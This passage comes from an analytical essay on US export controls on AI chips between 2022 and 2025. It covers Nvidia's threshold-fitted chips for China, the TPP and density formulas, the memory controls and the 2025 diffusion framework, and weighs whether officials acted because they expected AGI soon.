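The White House faced this kind of choice over Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. It could have extended the foreign direct product rule to them, but negotiated with the two governments instead. Buchanan described his position as "always maximalist" and said he would have liked to do more, and sooner, on both the machines and high-bandwidth memory. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, another 2025 interview, Sullivan accepted that negotiating had let China obtain more equipment than coercion would have. But he believed that bullying allies did real long-term harm, though he could not prove it.

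Sullivan also said that officials had not fought bitterly over this choice and that there was "a general sense" that they should try negotiation. That is hard to reconcile with most people in the White House being confident that AGI was a few years away, because someone with that view should have argued hard that a few years of Dutch and Japanese resentment was worth accepting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an official who expected AGI might have thought that he would need those allies even more. Sullivan also mentioned the risk of Chinese retaliation, a wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and the difficulty of winning support from American companies and a divided government.

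Viewing the controls as insurance explains why their supporters were willing to act before the danger was visible, which outright disbelief in AGI would not explain. McGuire noted that if the United States kept selling chips until AI became very powerful, a halt in sales would then take a few years to have its effect. Buchanan similarly said that a lead in compute "buys us time". He added that the United States would get no credit for a lead it failed to use, and that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

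Sullivan doesn't seem to think Washington has worked through these possibilities carefully. He told ChinaTalk that the right strategy for a world rapidly approaching AGI differs from the right one for a world of slower, uneven progress. He complained that the government and the AI companies were making strategy without working out how likely they thought each world was, or which measures made sense in both. He and Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration, have since set out eight scenarios for AI competition with China in a *Foreign Affairs* article, according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*.

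### Triolo's charge

Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, thinks belief in an AGI race influenced the controls much more than their official justification suggests. In his mid-2025 Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the policy to two ideas. One is compute governance, the proposal to manage the dangers of AI by controlling the hardware. AI safety researchers developed it, at first to address misuse of any kind. Triolo argues that in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, and to the fear that it would reach AGI first and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The other idea is that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

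Triolo also points to the people involved. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, which focuses heavily on catastrophic risks from AI. Former CSET staff went on to the White House and the Commerce Department, where, according to Triolo, they drove the controls and strongly influenced Sullivan.

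These connections show where officials found the argument that compute matters, and Buchanan's account of the scaling paper supports Triolo on this. But the connections don't show what officials wanted the controls to achieve, since someone can learn from AI safety researchers that chips are the scarce input and then use that knowledge against a military rival. Triolo's second idea, the choke point, doesn't have to involve AGI either. McGuire traced it to the first Trump administration's action against Huawei, saying that the Biden team took the same legal device and applied it to a whole country. Triolo wrote that officials were "now explicit" about their belief in a decisive advantage, but he was writing nearly three years after the rule.

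Buchanan and McGuire reply that the controls are justified without AGI. That argument defends the policy but doesn't establish why they wanted it, since someone can have a sufficient reason for a policy and still support it for a different reason.

Triolo would also dispute that the controls are worthwhile in every case. He estimates that they cost the semiconductor industry and its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and he also blames them for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, a greater danger of war over Taiwan, and the loss of cooperation with China on AI safety. These harms bear on officials' motives only if officials expected them, since only a very large benefit, such as AGI, could then have made the policy look sensible to them. Sullivan said that they considered retaliation before they acted and kept the controls narrow to avoid it. If he remembers correctly, they expected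 the harm to be fairly small.

In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of putting the government's powers behind American companies in a "race to AGI". Its sources include an interview Buchanan gave to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025.

That interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), is the most quoted evidence that Biden's officials believed in AGI. Klein defined AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, and said that Buchanan was among the people who had contacted him about its approach. Buchanan told him that the administration had been laying the foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and that the chip controls were a sound early step that bought time. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein,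 wrote in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. This is a much stronger belief than Sullivan's. Buchanan clearly held it by 2025, but he may not have held it when he was arguing for the controls in 2021.

### Memory after ChatGPT

All of the interviews date from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the rule, and AI had gone from a specialist subject to front-page news. Someone who bet on compute in 2021 and saw the bet succeed may easily remember foreseeing more than he did. Buchanan said his old hypotheses now felt "validated" and that he was proud to have acted "before the whole world woke up".

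Their current work may also incline them to play up AGI. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls and expects very powerful AI soon, and Buchanan advises Anthropic and other companies. But they also have a reason to play AGI down. Critics accuse them of gambling with the world economy on a speculative prediction, and the simplest defence is that the controls never depended on it. So a reader can't correct their testimony by assuming it is biased in one direction.

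Their writing from before 2022 is safer evidence. In the summer of 2020 Buchanan published a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He later said that it told policymakers to concentrate on computing power instead of data. He therefore held his central belief before he joined the government and more than two years before ChatGPT. However, he could believe that compute was important without forecasting AGI. The passage that Kendler quoted from the National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021, is not a forecast of AGI either, since it fits narrow military systems equally well.

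The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) recalls a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who later ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, declared the era of engagement with China over. The article predates the scaling paper and GPT-3, so Sullivan saw China as a rival before the technical results that his staff brought to him.

The text of the 2022 rule is also evidence of some of what officials believed at the time, and hindsight cannot have changed it. The condition on links between chips supports Chhabra's memory that officials were thinking about language models in 2022, and the separate control on supercomputers supports Buchanan's insistence that the military reasons were real. The evidence that officials believed AGI was only years away is what Buchanan, Chhabra and Sullivan said in 2025, after AI had improved for nearly three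 years much as the scaling laws had led them to expect.

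## The October 2023 and December 2024 revisions

Nvidia found a way round the chip limit within weeks of the October 2022 rule. The government took about a year to close that loophole, and two years to restrict the memory that AI chips depend on. These delays are a matter of record, whereas hindsight may have affected what Biden's officials remember believing.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 limit applied only to chips that met thresholds for both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed the links. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it added the H800, based on the H100. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, while the H800's run at 400 according to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, or 300 according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Del Sozzo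 et al. note that Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit calculations, which AI training hardly needs.

Slower links did limited harm, because programmers can often keep a chip calculating while it waits for data from other chips. According to *Wafer Wars*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, such chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work, and hundreds of thousands were shipped to China. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and adapted its software to their slower links.

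According to The Wire China, officials had hurried in 2022 partly to act before Chinese companies could acquire H100s. The H800 gave those companies most of what an H100 would have.

### Total processing performance and performance density

On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test. It had learned, it wrote, that chips below the 2022 limit could offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the processing score from 2022, now under the name TPP, and defined it more exactly:

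TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest score counts.

The second measure was new:

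performance density = TPP ÷ die area,

where the die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, measured in square millimetres. Only logic dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, into four equal chips. Each would score about 3,950, safely under 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the H100's, and a limit on density would catch it.

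A chip for data centres needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. BIS also created a lower tier for chips with densities below 5.92 that had either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. To send one of these to China, a seller had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while the export control agencies decided whether to object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming, were exempt from both tiers unless their TPP reached 4,800.

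The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Both figures are just over the upper limits. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and has a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. The A800 and H800 have the same TPP and density as the chips they were based on, because Nvidia had not reduced their speed at these bit lengths.

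| Chip | TPP | Performance density | China sales under the 2022 rule | China sales under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the new rule as a warning to chip designers against making high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover those chips too. Nvidia still designed new chips for the Chinese market. On 9 November, 23 days after the rule came out, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the company already had samples of three. The most powerful was the H20.

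Nvidia fitted the H20 to the thresholds with great precision. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits that makes a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just 32 points below the point at which a chip of its density would have entered the lower tier. Since the TPP was above 1,600, Nvidia also had to keep the density below 3.2. It did this by using the same large die as the H100 for less than a sixth of the processing power:

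2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

On any die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same TPP would have pushed the density to 3.2 or more. To stay under the density limit, Nvidia had to use a large, expensive die for a fairly slow chip. But BIS had set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 enough fast memory that Patel and his co-authors expected it to beat the H100 at running language models.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the limit to let China do AI, she would control the new chip "the very next day". The H20 was such a chip, but the Biden administration left it uncontrolled for the remaining thirteen months of its term. The Trump administration first restricted it in April 2025. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would have restricted it eventually.

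### Why the first gap stayed open for a year

The A800 was publicly known, and BIS understood the risk of delay. Some companies had asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, and BIS replied that waiting six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Chinese buyers then had nearly twice that long to stockpile A800s.

Some of the delay had technical causes. Deleting the link-speed test alone would have extended the controls to some gaming chips. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and worked out the new formula with a committee of industry specialists. The details were difficult even for BIS, which told one commenter that it had kept the link-speed test in the revised entry, although the published entry contains none. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who had presented the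 2022 rule, told The Wire China that officials did their best with the information they had, but that the information kept changing and they had to keep updating the line.

The government could probably have acted faster by sending Nvidia another letter about the A800 and working out the formula afterwards. In August 2022 it had stopped sales of the A100 and H100 with letters that took effect immediately, six weeks before it published a general rule.

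In The Wire China's account, four former officials recalled months of argument over the threshold for banning chips. One person said Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but that the White House and the three other agencies rejected the idea. The proposal would have left much of the gap open.

The delay is hard to reconcile with the closing-window view, at least as an account of what the whole government believed. If senior officials had been convinced that the next few years of compute would decide who reached AGI, they would probably not have let hundreds of thousands of capable training chips go to China while they argued about a threshold. Under the technology-denial view, a year's delay is regrettable but tolerable. Alternatively, a few people in the White House may have felt real urgency and needed a year to overcome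 resistance from a department that did not. The outcome gives that some support, since the officials who wanted the stricter threshold won, at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's revenue from China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

BIS closed a second gap in the same rule by extending the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated. It had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The extension covered the Chinese cloud company with a data centre in India, which the 2022 rule had missed. BIS only asked the public for ideas about Chinese companies that rent computing power from foreign providers. Rented chips can train a model as well as owned ones, so under the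 closing-window view this gap should have been urgent too.

BIS's official reasons also moved closer to the technology that now worried the White House. The agency wrote about "frontier" AI models and large "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of data. These terms fit ChatGPT's successors much better than the radar and missile systems BIS had emphasised a year earlier. BIS still described the danger in military terms, such as weapons design, targeting and cyber attacks. When one commenter pointed out that China's military mostly used older, domestic chips, BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the best chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers did.

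### Japan, the Netherlands and the trade in machines

BIS had restricted exports of chipmaking machines in October 2022 without waiting for Japan or the Netherlands. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said that month that the United States had gone first as a "down payment", to show its allies that it was ready to accept losses itself. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow. Japan's restrictions took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September.

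The three governments continued to disagree about which machines and Chinese companies to restrict, and about whether their citizens could service equipment in China. American rules were stricter on every point. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but was also clearly following the United States. He said his government could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with Washington.

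Meanwhile, sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. ASML's sales there rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chip, which the rules did not cover, and some buyers were probably stocking up before the next restriction. American toolmakers, which had persuaded many officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, also benefited. One person familiar with those discussions told The Wire China that this approach had let them do "a ton of business" in China and may have been a mistake.

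These sales fit poorly with two of the explanations. Chhabra thought the window would last until China could make its own chips in quantity, and on that view each useful machine shortened it. The machines were even more important to an official who simply wanted to keep China's industry behind for decades. An official who expected AGI very soon might have cared more about finished chips, because a factory needs years to turn new machines into large numbers of advanced ones. The concern for allies that Sullivan has described and the toolmakers' lobbying explain the leniency better.

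### High-bandwidth memory, two years later

In December 2024, with seven weeks left in Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) appeared alongside a rule that added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

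For memory, BIS again used a density, measured as the gigabytes per second a stack can transfer divided by its area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needed a licence. Del Sozzo et al. report that this generally allowed HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricted later versions. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that BIS also applied the limit to foreign-made memory through the foreign direct product rule. This was essential because South Korean companies make most of the world's supply. But BIS did not apply the limit to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its 96 gigabytes.

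That exemption may help explain why BIS had left memory out in 2022. Memory sold by itself is useful for AI only to buyers who have processors to attach it to. In October 2022 officials were trying to cut China off from both foreign AI processors and the means to make its own, and if that had worked, memory alone would have had little value there. By November 2023 it was not working. Patel and colleagues reported that month that large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, a processor made in China by SMIC whose performance fell between that of the A100 and the H100. Controlling memory was now an obvious way to limit Huawei's output, but BIS took another thirteen months to do it. The control also meant restricting sales by an allied country's most important companies, which may have added to the delay.

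Chinese companies had time to prepare. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider 2024), a ChinaTalk discussion from the day after the release, the participants described the rules as long expected and argued that Chinese stockpiling might already have made them partly obsolete. BIS had cited this danger when it refused to delay the 2022 rule. Buchanan has since said that he wanted to act sooner on memory, so at least one White House official saw the problem.

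The December rules also show what consequences the administration would accept. It extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines made anywhere in the world, a step it had avoided since 2022, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries that mattered most. It was more willing to provoke China than to provoke these allies. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports that Beijing responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and ammunition. Biden's officials left the rules in place and so accepted real harm, though most of it would fall on the next administration.

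### The Woodside summit

Biden met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after the October rule. A government that wanted to trade the controls for Chinese concessions would have had good reason to delay the rule until the meeting, or to offer to soften it.

According to the Chinese government, Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were damaging China's legitimate interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions. Biden made no concession on chips. According to the White House, he answered that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against its own security.

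China did get one Entity List concession just after the summit, when BIS removed a forensic science institute belonging to the Chinese police ministry. BIS had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had made the listing an obstacle to cooperation against the trade in chemicals for fentanyl. That cooperation then resumed. Biden's officials were willing to trade an export restriction for something they wanted, but they chose one that had nothing to do with computing power. This is good evidence against the trade-bargaining view for these years. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a believer in AGI and a traditional defence hawk would both have refused to trade away the chip controls.

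Diplomacy may still have affected the timing. Three members of Biden's cabinet, including Raimondo, visited Beijing between June and August 2023, and officials may have preferred not to publish a new ban around those visits. If so, the timing of the visits affected how long Nvidia could sell the A800, even though the controls themselves were not negotiable.

### Raimondo's doubts

In December 2024, the month her department published the memory controls, Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." At a defence conference that month, she said she had to make sure China could not simply buy restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. One person familiar with her negotiations with allies recalled that she was willing to pressure and threaten them.

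These statements are compatible if Raimondo thought the controls could slow China down but not stop it. Chhabra also believed that nobody could prevent China from eventually making advanced chips, and he saw that as a reason to use the time available. Raimondo's remark alone therefore doesn't show that she rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

The position Raimondo's department took in 2023 is more revealing. A chip equivalent to the A800 would have helped Chinese companies train large models during the years that matter under the closing-window view. Someone who held that view would not have offered Chinese companies such a chip to preserve Nvidia's sales. The White House could overrule Raimondo on where to draw the line, but BIS, part of her department, had to draft each rule, so her doubts may also have affected how quickly the rules appeared.

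## The January 2025 diffusion framework

Six weeks after restricting high-bandwidth memory, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It took legal effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, and was published in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule before then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Nobody can judge the framework by its results, but BIS explained at length what it expected AI to become.

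The earlier rules aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. BIS now also wanted to limit how many chips went to other countries, because a large enough cluster anywhere could train a leading model.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS required a licence to export any chip above the 2023 upper limits to any country, then exempted the buyers it trusted. This produced three groups of countries, usually called tiers.

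The top tier contained the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based there could buy any number of chips without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

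The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They still faced a presumption of denial.

The middle tier contained all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included Israel, Singapore, India, and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal.

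A country needed more than an alliance with the United States to qualify for the top tier. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded on the day the framework was released, Gregory Allen said officials had told him that they also wanted a record of cooperating on sensitive technology and stopping smugglers. He gave Turkey, Singapore and Israel as examples of friendly countries with a smuggling problem.

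### The caps and the ways past them

BIS set the limits for the middle tier in TPP, added up over all the chips in a shipment or a country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so anyone can convert the limits into H100s. Each country could import chips worth 790 million TPP under ordinary licences between 2025 and the end of 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

BIS would presume approval of chip exports up to a country's cap and refuse applications beyond it. BIS could double the cap if the country's government gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips.

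A buyer needed no licence to import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it certified that it was within the limit and the seller notified BIS. BIS planned to count only licensed chips against the national cap, so these small orders apparently would not have counted towards it. This relaxed the rules for some countries. Allen said governments had complained of long waits for licences to buy as few as a dozen chips.

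Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users", which BIS would vet once instead of examining each purchase. A "national" validated end user could come from any country outside the bottom tier and got an allowance for one country. A "universal" one had to be headquartered in a top-tier country and could build data centres almost anywhere with a single approval.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s |
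|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | up to 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one country, 25% in all countries outside the top tier | depends on the company's size |

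Kenya is Allen's example of a middle-tier country. Kenyan buyers could together import 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences, or up to 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. A hypothetical American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s worldwide and became a universal validated end user could install 7% of them, or 140,000, in Kenya on top of the national cap. It could place 500,000 in the middle tier as a whole. Because it is American, it would also have to keep at least half its total, 1 million, in the United States. To put another 7,000 in Kenya, it would first have to expand its worldwide total by 100,000.

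Validated companies' data centres had to meet the security standard that the US government demands for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data and undergo an outside audit every year. BIS prohibited windows in server rooms and required either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. Companies had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or army, and report every chip twice a year. They also had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains. They needed permission to train a model above BIS's threshold outside the top tier.

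### The first control on model weights

BIS also restricted exports of AI model weights for the first time. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a "closed" model, meaning one whose weights its developer has not published, if training it took 10^26 operations or more. That is about five times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Applications to export weights outside the top tier faced a presumption of denial, but a company from the top tier could store its own weights in a middle-tier country if the building was secure enough.

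The threshold was within reach of a middle-tier country. If a training run achieves 40% of the H100's full speed, which is an assumption for illustration, then 50,000 H100s perform

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second,

and reach 10^26 in about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. A country that put its entire cap into one cluster could therefore train a model at the threshold in two months. BIS nevertheless expected the cap to allow only models "short of the frontier", which suggests that it thought the best models would soon be well past 10^26.

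BIS gave two reasons for treating weights more strictly than chips. A thief (BIS's example was a terrorist group) can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so a single leak may be permanent. Anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to design a chemical weapon. BIS did not control the weights of weaker models because copies had already spread around the world.

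The framework also exempted models with published weights. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of published models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The framework also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would have loosened automatically whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a better model.

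The control on weights also partly closed the gap in the rules on rented computing power, on which BIS had only asked for ideas in 2023. A foreign company that rents American chips to train a model eventually wants the weights, and sending them abroad would now require a licence. BIS used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to extend this requirement to weights produced in other countries on chips under US jurisdiction. It also warned cloud companies that they might be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for the American subsidiary of a company from outside the top tier. But a Chinese company could still rent chips to train smaller models.

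Critics of the threshold think BIS measured the wrong thing. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) faults the framework for defining dangerous models mainly by training compute, when the danger depends on what a model does and how people use it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the rules depend on larger training runs remaining the main source of progress. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. Belfield defends such thresholds on practical grounds, arguing that regulators often learn what a model can do only after its training, when someone may already have stolen it.

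### What BIS expected of AI

BIS wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models "by several multiples each year" and planned to build clusters by the end of the decade that would be many times larger than any in existence. Its experts agreed that the next generation of models would make it much easier for people to threaten national security. BIS cited intelligence assessments on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, military uses and mass surveillance.

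As in 2022, BIS did not mention AGI, self-improving AI or a lasting lead when it explained the framework. It did write that national security required American "technological leadership" in AI, but it took this goal from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The company caps imply a more precise forecast. BIS set them after studying how large a cluster the best models would need, and aimed to keep each national validated end user "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The cap for the end of 2025 was 100,000 H100s, so BIS must have thought that the leading clusters had reached about that size a year earlier. That was realistic, because Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in Tennessee, according to Allen. The caps rose eightfold in two years, from 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 in early 2027. BIS expected very fast growth, but such growth would matter whether or not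 it led to AGI.

BIS was offering the middle tier the kind of "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected for rivals in 2022. A fixed one-year delay is an odd way to weaken a country for decades. It makes more sense if the year itself is useful, and BIS said a staged rollout would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. An official who expected AGI soon would also value a year, but BIS did not give that reason.

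The schedule ended in 2027, the year some AI executives had predicted very powerful AI would arrive. That is probably a coincidence. BIS said it wanted to give the industry three years of predictability and would set later caps in annual reviews.

### An emergency measure or a bet

Allen nevertheless treated AGI as central to the rule. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that its new model, o3, scored about 85% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test general reasoning. Allen said models had scored about 5% a month earlier. He said people in the industry had been wondering whether AI progress had stalled, and now saw "a clear runway". He cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected AGI during Trump's term. He also cited a newspaper article by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who argued that the first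 nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage. Allen called the framework a "break glass in case of emergency" tool. He said Biden's officials thought that the transformative moment was only a few years away and that extreme measures were worthwhile.

This is a clear statement of the closing-window view by a well-connected analyst. Allen reported conversations with officials about how they had chosen the top tier, but he did not attribute the belief about AGI to any of them. The people he quoted on that subject ran AI companies or had left government. o3's results can't explain the rule's design, because BIS had already been consulting other agencies about it for a year. At most, they made officials more eager to finish.

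Henry Farrell, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion even though he was "very confident" that AGI was not near. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he described the framework as five bets: that more compute will keep producing better AI, that AGI is near, that export controls work, that BIS has the staff to run them, and that the next administration will want to. He argued that if AGI was near after all, Washington would only have to stay ahead for long enough, not get everything right.

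Farrell's best evidence for a belief in AGI is an unnamed official who told the Financial Times that "every minute counts". The official said that the United States was in a "critical window" and that its models were six to 18 months ahead of China's. One would expect a believer in the closing-window view to talk this way, but the official did not say what would happen when the window closed. Farrell suggested AGI as the likely explanation. BIS also acted less urgently than the official spoke, giving companies four months to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the main security standards.

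### Objections and replies

Nvidia strongly opposed the rule because it wanted to sell its chips everywhere, and national caps would prevent that. Allen replied that Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so it could sell any chips barred from the middle tier to customers in safer countries without reducing its total sales. He noted that Nvidia had not told investors to expect any loss of revenue from the rule. His argument is good while chips are scarce, but the caps ran for three years, and Nvidia would lose sales if supply caught up with demand.

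Oracle, an American company that rents out data centres around the world, made the American-stack argument that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Allen's point about scarcity doesn't rebut this, since a customer who can't get an American chip has more reason to try a Chinese one. Allen replied that the framework made American technology more attractive to governments willing to choose a side. The United Arab Emirates had already agreed to give up Chinese AI technology in a deal involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and its diplomats had told Allen that the country did so because American technology was superior. His reply is weak if few other governments would make the same choice.

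The semiconductor industry's trade association complained mainly about the process. According to Allen, companies had about ten days to comment on an extremely complicated policy before its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments after the release and had received 67 by mid-May.

Governments in the middle tier objected partly to their lower status. The European Commission protested that Washington was treating some EU member states as less trustworthy than others, although they share a single market. Allen replied that trustworthy companies in countries such as Israel and Singapore could still qualify as national validated end users. But they would have to give BIS access to their records and accept its conditions on staff and suppliers, which a company in Germany could avoid.

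Unlike some other American companies, Microsoft was not hostile to the framework. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company could comply fully. Allen thought this was probably because a country that had used up its cap could get more chips by inviting in a validated cloud company, and most of the large ones are American.

### Four readings of the rule

These incentives suggest a plan for commercial dominance, but that motive explains some of the framework's conditions better than it explains the rule itself. An American company had to keep half its compute at home, and any validated company had to avoid Chinese equipment. Bloomberg reported, in a passage Farrell quotes, that the broader goal was to ensure the United States and its allies always had more computing power than the rest of the world. But a government interested chiefly in sales would not have capped its most valuable chip company's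 exports to about 120 countries. French or Japanese cloud companies could also become universal validated end users.

BIS may instead have mainly wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. As in 2023, it cited purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it chose the top tier partly by how well governments prevented diversion. It issued a companion rule on checking customers in the same week, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). This reading explains the worldwide licence, the reports on every chip and the background checks. It can also explain part of the 12-month delay, because if China was already six to 18 months behind, a stolen cluster of last year's size would help it less.

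Security concerns don't fully explain the framework. A company that had passed every security check still faced a cap that BIS had calculated from the size of the leading clusters, and an American company had to keep half its compute in the United States even if it had never lost a chip. BIS wanted to influence where the most powerful AI was developed, as well as prevent its theft.

That aim resembles nuclear non-proliferation. Four months before the rule, Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In Belfield's version, countries would regulate advanced AI, supervised by an international agency, and only those that complied could import the best chips. He thought chips suited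 such a system even better than nuclear materials. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he considered has six to 59 manufacturers.

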